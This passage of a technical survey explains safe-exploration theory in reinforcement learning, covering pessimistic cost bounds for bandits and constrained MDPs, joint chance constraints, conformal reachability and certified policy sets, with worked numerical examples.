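The best safe policy, π\*, often uses the entire budget b. Its pessimistic cost then stays above b as long as any uncertainty remains, so the learner cannot choose it. The usual regret proof fails in this case because it relies on π\* being available.

The repair is a mixture policy, which runs π₀ with probability 1 − α and π\* with probability α. Its pessimistic cost is at most

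(1 − α)(b − ξ + 2Cβ(π₀)) + α(b + 2Cβ(π\*)),

and this stays within b for every α up to

(ξ − 2Cβ(π₀)) / (ξ − 2Cβ(π₀) + 2Cβ(π\*)).

If ξ is 2 and the half-widths Cβ are 0.5 for π₀ and 1.5 for π\*, the mixture can include π\* with probability 0.25. When both half-widths fall to 0.1, this probability rises to 0.9.

The mixture earns less than π\*, but the shortfall shrinks with the uncertainty. Kitamura and colleagues make the reward bonus C′ larger than C by a factor that grows with 1/ξ, which raises the mixture's optimistic reward to at least r(π\*). The learner chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward, so its choice also has an optimistic reward of at least r(π\*). Its loss in that round is at most a multiple of its uncertainty about the policy it has just run. Summing these losses over K rounds gives regret of order d²/ξ² + √(d³K)/ξ, leaving out logarithms. The learner never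 has to compute the mixture, which appears only in the proof.

Mixing also removes a limitation of SafeOpt and SafeMDP, which never cross unsafe ground to reach something better. Suppose crossing the ridge to the plateau has a cost of 50, staying on the near side has a cost of 0, and the budget is 5. A policy that crosses in one episode out of ten has an expected cost of 5 and counts as safe. The regret bound can therefore compare the learner with the best safe policy overall, even if the learner could not reach it through certified states, but only because an expected-cost limit permits rare disasters.

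### From a safe action to a safe policy

Earlier bandit algorithms did not need a period of running π₀. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, a 2020 paper that Kitamura and colleagues build on, assumes a safe action instead.

In that paper, the learner knows the safe action's cost, so it estimates only the part of each action's cost that this knowledge doesn't determine. The safe action has no such part, so its pessimistic cost equals its true cost, and the policy that always plays it satisfies the constraint from the first round. If the safe action's cost is unknown, the learner can estimate it in a warm-up phase, as *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) describes.

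In a CMDP the limit applies to a whole episode, so the safe seed must be a complete policy rather than a single action. The bandit shortcut is not available because such a policy can be a complicated function of the state that no single vector represents. The margin ξ replaces that shortcut by allowing for the learner's uncertainty about its own safe policy.

### The same proof in a CMDP

The new difficulty in episodic problems is that the learner also has to estimate the transition probabilities. If it knew them, it could calculate how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. A policy would then be a known vector of visit frequencies, its expected cost would be linear in that vector, and the bandit proof would need little change.

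In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), Liu, Zhou and colleagues solved this for tabular problems, which have few enough states to keep separate estimates for each. They borrowed the combination of optimism about reward and pessimism about cost from constrained bandits, and obtained regret of order √K with no violation in any episode. Their learner runs π₀ until the pessimistic estimate of π₀'s cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. After that, a linear program finds the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within budget.

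Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, refined the method. Their pessimistic cost for action a in state s has three parts:

ĉ(s, a) + (uncertainty about the cost) + H · (uncertainty about the next state)

The factor H appears because a wrong prediction of the next state can change the cost of every remaining step. The learner is also optimistic about the transitions when it looks for reward, which reduces the regret bound by a factor of √S.

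The algorithm of Bura and colleagues starts by running π₀ for a fixed number of episodes, of order S²AH⁴/ξ². Before constants and logarithms, this formula gives about 4,000 episodes for their first test, a simulated problem with three states, two actions, six steps and a margin of 2.4. It gives about 550,000 for their second, in which a base station fills a video buffer with 21 possible levels. In both tests, neither this algorithm nor that of Liu and colleagues violated the constraint, while an algorithm without pessimism violated it heavily. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues kept running π₀ for long stretches. Bura and colleagues used the interval widths from the theory, which the experiments with SafeOpt and SafeMDP did not, so their tests are relevant to the joint guarantee, although only in very small problems.

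A rover that navigates by camera cannot use a linear program that grows with the number of states. Kitamura and colleagues therefore assume that a known list of d features describes each state and action, and that transition probabilities are linear in those features. The learner can then use experience in one state to learn about every state with similar features, and the regret bound no longer depends on the number of states.

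Their learner gives each action a score that combines its optimistic reward with its pessimistic safety, and picks actions with higher scores more often. A single weight sets the importance of safety. The learner searches for the smallest weight at which the policy passes the pessimistic test, and runs π₀ if even the largest weight fails. It runs π₀ for at most order (d³H⁴/ξ²) · log(KH/δ) episodes, which is again logarithmic in K. An earlier algorithm for the same setting needed computation of order K^H, which is 10⁶⁰ for 1,000 episodes of 20 steps, and it did not prevent violations.

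The mixture argument has to be adjusted because switching between two safe policies during an episode can be unsafe. Suppose one policy steers a rover around the left side of a crater and the other steers it around the right. A rover that chose between them at every step could end up in the crater. The proof therefore averages the visit frequencies of the two policies, which has the same effect as tossing a coin once at the start of each episode to choose a policy. The cost of the mixture is then the average of the two policies' costs, as in the bandit problem.

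### What the horizon costs

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tightens the estimates in Bura and colleagues' algorithm and gives the best tabular bound among these results. The table omits constants, logarithms and, for the CMDPs, terms that do not grow with K.

| Problem | Source | Regret bound | Factor from H at H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bandit | Kitamura and colleagues | d^1.5 √K / ξ + d²/ξ² | none |
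| Tabular CMDP | Liu and colleagues | H³ S^1.5 √(AK) / ξ | 8,000 |
| Tabular CMDP | Bura and colleagues | H³ S √(AK) / ξ | 8,000 |
| Tabular CMDP | *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | H^2.5 S √(AK) / ξ | about 1,800 |
| Linear CMDP | Kitamura and colleagues | H⁴ d^2.5 √K / ξ | 160,000 |

All of the bounds grow with √K and 1/ξ, as in the bandit problem, but they are much larger because of the horizon. Part of the increase is only a change of scale, since the reward and the margin can each be up to 20 times as large in a 20-step episode as in a single step.

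A fairer comparison is the amount of data at which each bound becomes informative. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no learner can lose more than H per episode, or HK over K episodes, so a regret bound above HK is uninformative. With ten features and a margin equal to a tenth of the largest possible cost, the leading term of the bandit bound drops below the trivial limit after about 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The linear CMDP bound does so after about 1.6 trillion episodes of 20 steps. The safety guarantee holds from the first episode in both cases, but the CMDP theorem gives no useful guarantee about reward for any realistic amount of data.

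These bounds are upper limits, and an algorithm may do much better. For bandits, any safe algorithm must in some cases have regret of order √(AK) or 1/ξ², whichever is larger. This lower bound doesn't settle whether 1/ξ has to multiply √K. When the margin is a fixed share of H, the best tabular bound is within a factor of about √S of the regret that is unavoidable even without a safety constraint.

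### Finding a safer policy to start from

The safe policy a designer knows may have only a small margin, even when other policies have much larger ones. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, distinguish the known policy's margin, ξ, from the largest margin of any policy, ρ. In their setting, rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, while costs come from a fixed, unknown distribution.

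Their learner really does toss a coin at the start of each episode. If the policy it wants to try has a pessimistic cost of w, and π₀ costs at most c₀, it runs π₀ with probability

(w − b) / (w − c₀).

With a budget of 10, w = 18 and c₀ = 8, that probability is 0.8, and the expected cost is at most 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 18 = 10. A larger margin between c₀ and the budget allows faster exploration. If c₀ were 2, the learner could try the new policy in half of all episodes instead of a fifth.

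The algorithm therefore first looks for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, staying within the budget throughout, and then uses that policy in place of π₀. Regret falls to order √K/ρ + 1/(ξρ), ignoring factors that depend on the problem's size. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve on this dependence on K, ξ and ρ.

The proof of the lower bound uses a bandit problem with three actions. Two of them are attractive, but the learner does not know which of the two has the low cost. To be safe in either case, it can choose them with a combined probability of only about ξ/ρ per round. Each time it tries one, it gains information of order ρ², so it gains about ξρ per round and needs about 1/(ξρ) rounds to tell them apart. With a ξ of 0.01 and a ρ of 0.1, that is about 1,000 rounds. A small margin therefore increases the number of rounds needed even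 in bandits, and so also in CMDPs, which include bandits as a special case.

### Zero violation and sublinear violation

Many CMDP papers promise something weaker than safety in every episode. They bound the total violation over K episodes by an amount that grows more slowly than K, and they calculate this total in different ways:

- **Weak violation** adds up c(πₖ) − b over all episodes and counts the result only if it is positive, so cheap episodes cancel expensive ones.
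- **Strong violation** adds up only the positive differences, so nothing cancels between episodes.

*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which half of the K policies are 1 below the limit and half are 1 above it. The weak violation, which lets these differences cancel, is 0, while the strong violation, which counts only the excesses, is K/2. Costs can also cancel between steps within an episode. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) avoids this by adding up the excess cost of every step.

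Harm can keep accumulating even when the strong violation grows only as √K, where K is the number of episodes. The total may rise from 100 after 10,000 episodes to 1,000 after a million, even though the average per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

These weaker guarantees are useful when no safe policy is known. As Xiong and colleagues point out, a learner that knows nothing about its environment cannot be sure that its first action is safe, so it cannot guarantee zero violation. Zhu and colleagues achieve regret and strong violation of order √K without a known safe policy, even if an opponent changes the constraints between episodes. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) obtains the same rates when the learner must also estimate the safety limit, but its measure of violation lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

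Other algorithms keep the total violation nearly constant as K grows. Liu and colleagues' algorithm does this when the learner knows the cost of some safe policy but not the policy itself. The algorithm is primal-dual, meaning that it penalizes cost and increases the penalty when the policy exceeds the limit. It also uses a limit stricter than the true one, by a margin that shrinks over time.

A constant bound can still be large. With ten states, four actions, 20 steps and a margin of 2, the main term of their bound is about 3 billion before constants and logarithms. An episode can exceed the limit by at most 20, so the bound holds trivially for the first 160 million episodes. Their measure also lets episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) proves a nearly constant bound on violations without this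 cancellation, but its regret bound is of order K^(5/6) instead of √K. For a million episodes, K^(5/6) is 100,000 and √K is 1,000.

A guarantee of zero violation may also cover only the final policy. In February 2026, Liu, Li and Yang, in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, determined how many episodes are needed to find a policy within ε of the best. If the final policy may exceed the limit by ε, the number is of order SAH³/ε², the same as with no constraint. If it may not exceed the limit, the number is of order SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²). In the example with ten states and an ε of 1, this raises the number from 320,000 to 32 million when ρ is 2. The result suits training in a simulator better than training on a real machine, because the learner may run unsafe policies along the way and the bound on violations during learning again lets episodes below the limit cancel those above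 it.

### Keeping every policy update safe

Most practical systems adjust the parameters of one policy in small steps instead of solving for the best policy in each episode. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) proves a safety guarantee for this kind of learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's responses, and the learner never receives a numerical reward or cost. The learner also runs slightly altered copies of the policy to find out which way to adjust it, and the guarantee covers these copies too.

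The method maximises

expected reward + η · Σᵢ log(margin of constraint i),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as a margin approaches zero, so it pushes the policy away from the boundary. The learner uses pessimistic estimates of the margins and chooses each step so that no margin shrinks by more than half. A margin of 0.4 could drop to 0.2 in one update, but not to zero.

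The proof requires a starting policy with a positive margin, known limits on how fast the values change with the parameters, and, whenever constraints are nearly violated, a direction that improves all of them at once. The guaranteed margin shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints, and for three constraints it is below 0.00001η even in the best case.

The margins were much larger in the experiments. In a simulated problem with six states and three constraints, the smallest margin of any policy the learner ran was 0.048. A primal-dual method earned more reward, but up to 68.9% of its successive policies were unsafe. Chen and colleagues then adjusted eight parameters of a small language model, using scoring models in place of human judges. Their method produced no unsafe policies and raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of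 its policies were unsafe.

The language-model test treats each prompt as a state and the whole response as one action, so it is in effect a contextual bandit problem. Only the six-state simulation tests the method on a sequence of decisions. The theory also requires far more feedback than people could give. For eight parameters and an accuracy of 0.1, the bound is about 300 billion human judgments, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

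## From safety in each round to safety over a whole trajectory

The CMDP algorithms keep the expected cost of every episode within a budget, but this still permits rare disasters. Some happen because the learner has wrong beliefs, for instance that a slope is firm when it is loose sand. Others happen because the rover's wheels slip on a slope the learner knows well. A single confidence event covers wrong beliefs throughout learning, but every run brings a new chance of a slip. Suppose the confidence event fails with probability 5%, and a policy leaves safe ground in 2% of its runs. After 100 runs, the probability that the confidence event has failed is still 5%, but the chance that at least one run has left safe ground is about 87%. A bandit limit on mean cost, such as SafeOpt's, protects only against wrong beliefs.

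### Realized cost in a bandit problem

Random harm matters in bandit problems too, if each round is a patient. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, study a learner that chooses a drug dose α between 0 and 1 for each patient. The side effects of the dose are

cost = g(α) · (c(X) + noise),

where X describes the patient, c(X) is unknown, and g is a known function that rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at the full dose. A larger dose makes side effects worse on average and also less predictable. The limit τ applies to the realized cost, meaning what this patient actually suffers, and it must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. A dose meets the requirement if

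g(α) · (c(X) + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where κ bounds the spread of the noise. Suppose τ and c(X) are both 0.5 and κ is 0.2. A limit on mean cost would allow the full dose, and with symmetric noise half of all such patients would then exceed τ. With δ at 1%, the stricter rule allows g(α) to be at most about 0.45.

Since the learner does not know c(X), it uses a pessimistic estimate, which may fail with probability of order δ′. This risk applies once across all rounds, while δ is a new risk for every patient. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's tests, their algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds. A bandit algorithm that limited only the expected cost exceeded it in 13% to 24% of rounds, depending on the threshold.

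### What a joint chance constraint requires

In a sequential problem, risk also accumulates within a run. If each of 100 steps is safe with probability 99%, independently of the others, the whole run is safe with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021) prove a safety guarantee for each step separately. Their learner controls a simulated quadrotor and knows exactly how it moves, so wrong beliefs play no part. Before each action, a planner checks a short sequence of future steps and adjusts the action if any of them has a probability above ε of being unsafe. The theorem allows an average of up to εT unsafe states in T training steps, so an ε of 1% would allow 10,000 in a million steps. Their experiment had none in a million steps, because they gave the planner a safe set slightly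 smaller than the true one, which left the quadrotor room to recover.

Under a limit on expected total cost, the permitted risk of failure depends on the cost assigned to it. With a budget of 1, a crash with a cost of 100 may happen in up to 1% of runs, and one with a cost of 1,000 in up to 0.1%. The designer can therefore set the permitted risk by choosing the cost of a crash, though this becomes harder when failed runs differ in length or severity.

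A trajectory-level chance constraint directly limits the probability that a run includes an unsafe step. Control engineers call it a joint chance constraint because all the steps must be safe together with probability at least 1 − δ. A more general version requires the total cost of a run to stay within a budget d with probability at least 1 − δ. The two versions are the same if each unsafe step has cost 1, each safe step has cost 0, and d is zero.

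### Union bounds over steps

The simplest way to meet a joint constraint is to divide δ among the steps. This works because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). If δ is 5% and is split equally over 100 steps, each step may have at most a 0.05% chance of being unsafe.

If the risks at different steps are independent, this wastes very little, since the total risk is 4.9%. It wastes much more when unsafe steps cluster. For example, a rover that slides into a crater may spend its last 20 steps there. The union bound counts 20 unsafe steps, although only one run has failed, so it allows such slides in just 0.25% of runs instead of 5%.

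Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, work out what this caution costs. They study the substitute that Wachi and colleagues describe, a CMDP that limits the expected number of unsafe steps, in this case to δ per run. The reward it gives up, compared with the best policy under the joint constraint, is at most

λδT/(T + 1),

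where T + 1 is the number of steps and λ measures how quickly the best achievable reward rises as the permitted share of unsafe steps grows. If λ is 2 and δ is 0.05, the loss is less than 0.1. The union bound is therefore cheap in tasks where safety hardly conflicts with reward. The result assumes that the learner can represent every possible policy.

Chen and colleagues also show how to estimate the way the probability of a fully safe run changes with the policy's parameters, so that a learner can constrain that probability directly. They tested this on a simulated lunar lander that had to stay below a speed limit throughout its descent, with a target of 95% safe runs. The lander stayed below the speed limit in 84.3% of runs when trained without a constraint, 89.0% with a limit on cumulative cost, and 95.3% with the better of their two direct methods. In a simulated car navigation task,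 the direct method raised safety from 89% to 99% and nearly doubled the return compared with a cumulative limit. These figures describe trained policies, which the learner found by trial and error, and the theory guarantees safety only on average over training.

### Tracking the remaining budget

A learner can avoid the union bound by computing the probability of failure for the whole run. When the limit applies to total cost, this probability depends on the cost so far as well as the current state. For example, a rover that has already slipped once is closer to its limit than a rover at the same spot that has not slipped. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) therefore adds the remaining cost budget to the state.

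For a given policy, let q(s, b, h) be the probability that a run ends over budget if it is in state s at step h with a budget of b left. At the final step H, q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. For earlier steps,

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b′, h + 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, a is the action the policy takes, and b′ is the budget left after that action. This is a Bellman recursion, a calculation that starts at the last step and works backwards.

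Suppose a rover has to cross three stretches of sand, slips on each with probability 0.1, and is allowed at most one slip. The table gives its probability of exceeding that limit.

| Stretches left | One slip still allowed | No more slips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.271 |

Suppose the rover has three stretches left and is allowed one slip. It slips on the next stretch with probability 0.1, which leaves a risk of 0.19, and gets across with probability 0.9, which leaves a risk of 0.01. The total risk is 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.028.

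A learner does not know the slip probability, so at every step of the recursion it uses the worst probabilities that the data still allow:

q̄(s, b, h) = max Σ p(s′) · q̄(s′, b′, h + 1),

where the maximum is over all distributions p in the confidence set for that state and action. Lu and Yi call the result a Bellman distributional certificate. If the data allow a slip probability of up to 0.15, the pessimistic risk for the three stretches is 6.1%. With a δ of 5%, the learner must reject the policy, although its true risk is 2.8%. Once more data have lowered the upper limit to 0.12, the pessimistic risk is 4.0% and the policy passes.

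The two sources of failure now have separate bounds. The probability that at least one confidence set misses the truth is at most δ′, and the probability of a bad run when all the sets are right is at most δ. Lu and Yi build one confidence set for each state and action and reuse it for every step, budget level and policy, so they don't have to divide δ′ among the policies. The CMDP algorithms also avoid this division when they share data between policies.

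Their main theorem says how many samples the learner needs. Suppose it must return a policy that meets the chance constraint and earns within ε of a comparison policy, which is the best one whose failure probability is below δ by a margin of at least ρ. With S states, A actions and a discount factor γ, the number of samples is of order

SA · [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)].

Lu and Yi prove that, in the worst case, any learner needs at least this many samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The ε term is the number of samples needed to find a policy that earns enough reward, and it is the same as in an MDP with no safety constraint. The ρ term is the number needed to certify policies close to the safety limit. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, each term comes to 100,000 samples per state-action pair. Halving ρ would quadruple the ρ term.

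This does not make the problem computationally easy. The theorem assumes that each action has only a few possible results and that the learner has a planner that can find the best certified policy. Lu and Yi do not claim that such a planner would run in reasonable time. They also round costs up and budgets down, which keeps the certificate valid but can exclude policies whose total cost often falls just short of the limit.

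They tested the method on a simulated power network with a storage battery, where at most 15% of runs were allowed to exceed a limit on overloads. With 5,000 samples per state and action, the learner found the best policy in all 60 trials. A comparison method, which replaced the chance constraint with a limit on expected cost strict enough to imply it, could not certify any policy with up to 10,000 samples. With perfect knowledge of the network, its best policy earned only about 0.2% less than the best policy under the chance constraint, so the stricter limit increased the data needed far more than it reduced the reward.

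All of these samples come from a generative model, which returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. A rover learning this way would have to drive at full speed from the edge of a crater as many times as the estimates need. SafeOpt's learner may jump to any option it has already certified as safe, whereas Lu and Yi's learner may also sample options it has not certified. Lu and Yi's safety guarantee therefore covers only the final policy, not the actions taken during learning.

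Lu and Yi's second algorithm learns a candidate policy from ordinary runs, then tests it on new ones. The test takes about 74,000 runs with one constraint, ρ = 0.01 and δ′ = 5%. If the candidate is unsafe, the algorithm detects this from failures during those runs.

### When failed runs are cheap

A chance constraint limits how often runs fail, but a controller may still lower its cost by deliberately choosing an input that fails. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between two inputs. One costs nothing and always fails, while the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If at least 25% of runs must succeed, the lowest-cost policy is to choose between them with a fair coin toss, which gives exactly 25% success at an average cost of 0.5. Always choosing the second input would double both the success rate and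 the cost.

The same thing happened with a simulated robot that had to reach a target within 15 steps with a probability of 60%, while moving as little as possible. The standard controller met the requirement partly by keeping the robot near its starting point in many runs, where it failed but barely moved. In the other runs, the robot took a long, cautious route.

Schmid and colleagues propose to minimise only the cost of safe runs, because the battery a robot saved doesn't matter if it crashed. If failed runs were simply dropped from the average, the controller could lower its average cost by crashing whenever a run became expensive. They therefore let the optimiser give each run a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies both its cost and its contribution to the required 60%. An expensive run can then have a weight of zero even if it is safe, so crashing gives the controller no advantage.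 To compute the weights, the controller adds the cost so far to the state, much as Lu and Yi add the remaining budget.

The table shows the average cost of failed and successful runs in four obstacle layouts, over 1,000 simulated runs for each controller.

| Layout | Standard, failed | Standard, successful | Repaired, failed | Repaired, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 16.38 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
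| Simple with slit | 0.68 | 16.23 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 13.30 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 9.21 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

With the repair, the cost of successful runs falls by 1% to 24%. The cost of failed runs is much higher than before because they are now real attempts that went wrong on risky shortcuts. Both controllers aimed for 60% success, so the repair changes which runs fail but does not make failure rarer.

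A limit on the probability of exceeding a budget has a related gap, because a run that has gone over budget counts as failed whatever happens next. A rover that was allowed one slip and has slipped twice gains nothing under the constraint by avoiding a third, unless the designer also penalizes further damage.

### Conformal reachability

Lu and Yi's certificate works only for systems with a finite set of states. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) certifies policies for systems with continuous states, such as drones, and makes no assumption about how smooth or random the system is.

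One method trains a neural network to predict where a policy will take the system at each future step, then corrects for the network's errors with conformal prediction. Conformal prediction compares the predictions with the actual outcomes of a set of calibration runs and chooses an interval wide enough to cover a given share of the errors, such as 90%. A new run of the same policy, from a start state drawn in the same way, then falls inside the interval with at least that probability, even if the network predicts poorly. The intervals cover both prediction errors and random transitions without having to separate them. A reachability analysis then checks whether the intervals contain any unsafe states.

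The intervals must hold at every step of a run. With a union bound, 90% coverage of a 50-step run requires 99.8% coverage at each step. Ma and colleagues also tried a method that calibrates one score per run, the largest weighted error at any step, which should give tighter intervals. In most of their tests the two methods gave nearly the same result, because the errors stayed similar from step to step. In one drone task the union bound did better.

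Their theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of a safe run:

(v − √(log(2/δ′)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ′).

Here v is the share of N sampled start states from which the intervals avoid all unsafe states, α is the share of runs that the intervals may miss, and δ′ is the chance that the sampled start states are misleading. Ma and colleagues set N to 2,000, α to 0.1 and δ′ to 0.05. With these values, the bound is only about 83% even if every start state passes. A smaller α would raise this maximum but also widen the intervals, making them more likely to include an unsafe state.

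In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, their method certified its policy for 50 steps or more. None of the five comparison methods produced a policy with a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Two of those methods obtained long guarantees for drones, but mainly because the drones learned to stay almost still.

The guarantee applies to one fixed policy. Changing the policy changes the prediction errors, so the learner needs new calibration runs. Training also starts with random actions in the environment, so Ma and colleagues' method, like Lu and Yi's, does not protect the learning phase.

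### Protecting the learning phase

Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, prove a safety guarantee for the whole trajectory, including learning. In one example, a free-flying robot must move a payload of unknown mass. The mass stays the same throughout the task, so a wrong belief about it affects every step. A union bound over steps would count this one error at every step. It would also require a known number of steps, and the robot cannot know in advance how long it will need to learn.

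They instead build a joint confidence set for the parameters of the robot's motion, adapting a result from the theory of linear bandits. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true parameters at all times. For any planned sequence of actions, they consider every state the robot could reach under any parameters in the set and any possible disturbance. The robot carries out the plan only if all of those states are safe.

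Suppose the payload could weigh from 2 to 8 kg. A fast turn might be safe at 2 kg but send the robot into a wall at 8 kg, so the robot begins with gentle pushes. Once these have narrowed the range to 4 to 5 kg, the same turn may be safe for every remaining mass. Before carrying out an exploratory plan, the robot must also make sure that it ends in a region where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely, just as a learner using SafeMDP makes sure it can get back safely before it moves.

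With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot satisfies all its constraints at every step, however long the task takes and even if the goal is unreachable. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly uses a single success event. Because its confidence sets never grow, the policies known to be safe at the start remain available in every later episode.

The proof by Lew and colleagues requires a starting region within which the known controller can keep the system for every possible payload. It also assumes that a neural network, trained beforehand on data from similar systems, can represent the true motion exactly and that its initial uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. Lew and colleagues suggest checking both assumptions about the network on held-out data.

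Lew and colleagues assume that random disturbances have a known maximum size, and the robot plans for the worst of them at every step, so the disturbances add nothing to δ. The robot can then fail only if the confidence event does not hold, as in a bandit problem. Gaussian disturbances have no maximum size, so no plan could be safe against all of them, and each step would again add its own risk.

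## Proofs for continuous systems with unknown dynamics

Most proofs for continuous systems since Lew and colleagues' assume Gaussian disturbances and settle for a limit on expected cost. The learner still has to discover its own dynamics, meaning the function f in

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) + noise.

Uncertainty about f is harder to handle than uncertainty about a cost. If a learner misjudges the cost of each step by 0.01, its total for 30 steps is off by at most 0.3. An error about f shifts the predicted state, and the next prediction then starts from the wrong place. If each prediction is off by up to ε, and one step can stretch the distance between two states by a factor L, the error after h steps can reach

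ε(Lʰ − 1) / (L − 1).

With ε = 1 cm and L = 1.2, this is 26 cm after 10 steps, 1.9 m after 20 and 12 m after 30.

Gaussian noise reduces the effect of model errors. Suppose a rover's position after each step varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A model that is 1 mm off then predicts almost the same spread of positions as the true dynamics, so the error at each step changes the expected future cost by at most 1% of its largest possible value. Over 30 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, the future cost is at most 30, and the total error is at most 30 × 1% × 30 = 9. This bound grows with the square of the horizon. With weaker assumptions about the noise, the amount of data required in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* would grow exponentially with the horizon.

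These proofs certify a policy against a set of plausible models that the learner builds from its data. The set contains every function that stays within β standard deviations of the mean prediction at every state and action. The confidence event is that the true dynamics f lie in this set in every episode. When it holds, a policy is safe if its expected cost is within budget under every model in the set. Finding the model with the highest expected cost is usually intractable, because a model may err in a different direction at every state. The methods differ mainly in how they avoid this search.

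### Stable regions, planned returns and emergency stops

One approach certifies a region of states with a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number v, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If a controller lowers v at every step from anywhere in the region v ≤ 10, the system cannot leave that region. When the dynamics are uncertain, the controller must lower v under every plausible model. For example, the learner can certify a state with v = 8 if the plausible next states have values between 6 and 7.5, but it needs more data if those values go up to 8.5.

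In 2017, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues used Lyapunov functions to prove safety and near-optimality in continuous MDPs. Wendl and colleagues point out that this method requires resetting the system at every time step and dividing the state space into a grid. The resets let the learner sample any certified option next, as in a bandit, so the proof does not have to cover travel between measurements. The grid restricts the method to small systems, since a four-dimensional state space with 100 divisions per dimension already needs 100 million cells.

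Predictive control replaces these resets with a planned return. As in Lew and colleagues' method, every plan must end in a safe region where a known controller can take over. The learner carries out only the first action of the plan and then looks for a new one. If it finds none, it can follow the rest of the old plan to the safe region. Unlike SafeMDP, predictive control certifies only the route the learner is about to take.

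Koller and colleagues proved safety for a method of this kind in 2018. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) objects that this method has no guarantee of near-optimal reward and takes a lot of computation to run in real time. Prajapat and colleagues later used predictive control to ensure that the learner can always return to a safe state, without computing the whole safe set.

MASE, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, assumes an emergency stop that returns the learner directly to the start from any state, so the learner needs no model of the dynamics to stay safe. In each state, it makes a pessimistic estimate of the immediate cost of every action, chooses among the actions whose estimates are within the limit, and uses the emergency stop if there are none. For safety, this is again a contextual bandit problem, in which the state is the context and the stop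 is a safe seed available in every round. A single confidence event about the cost function covers every step.

The same scheme works for a limit on the total cost of each run, because the next action's cost can be limited to whatever remains. If the limit is 20 and the run's cost so far is 19.5, the learner may choose only actions with a pessimistic cost of at most 0.5.

The learner also receives a penalty for each stop, so it learns to avoid states with no safe action. The penalty is small while the costs in a state are uncertain, since early stops are often false alarms, and it grows as the estimates improve. Suppose the best policy always stays below the limit by a margin ζ. Once every cost estimate is accurate to within ζ/2, the pessimistic test allows all of that policy's actions, and a large enough penalty no longer changes which policy is best.

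All this depends on the assumption that the stop is available and harmless everywhere, which Wendl and colleagues call restrictive. It can hold for a car on a test track, where a human driver can take over, but not for a rover in a Martian crater, where nobody can lift it out. They suggest that where human help is too expensive, the learner would have to learn to return to the start by itself.

### Certified sets of policies

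As and colleagues need a reset only at the end of each episode. Their algorithm, ActSafe, applies SafeOpt's certification rule to whole policies. A new policy π joins the certified set if some certified policy π′ satisfies

(worst plausible cost of π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ b,

where b is the budget and D bounds the difference in expected cost between the two policies. D plays the part of L · d(x, x′) in SafeOpt, but it is much larger because a small change in action affects every later state. Take an episode of 50 steps that cost at most 1 each, with Lipschitz constants of 1 and noise of 0.1. If the two policies' actions differ by just 0.001 at every step, D is about 25, half the largest possible cost of the episode.

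ActSafe at first only explores, running in each episode the certified policy whose path has the most uncertain dynamics, and then switches to maximising reward. As et al. prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode is safe and the final policy is within ε of the best policy it could have reached through a given number of expansions. The required number of exploratory episodes grows with T⁶/ε², where T is the number of steps, and with terms for the complexity of the dynamics. Doubling T therefore multiplies the required number of episodes by at least 64.

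The algorithm in the theorem is hard to implement for continuous states. The practical version skips the comparison between policies and directly tests whether a policy's worst plausible cost is within the budget. This test would preserve the safety guarantee if the learner could find the worst plausible model exactly, but in the experiments the learner only approximates it.

### The switching rule in SOOPER

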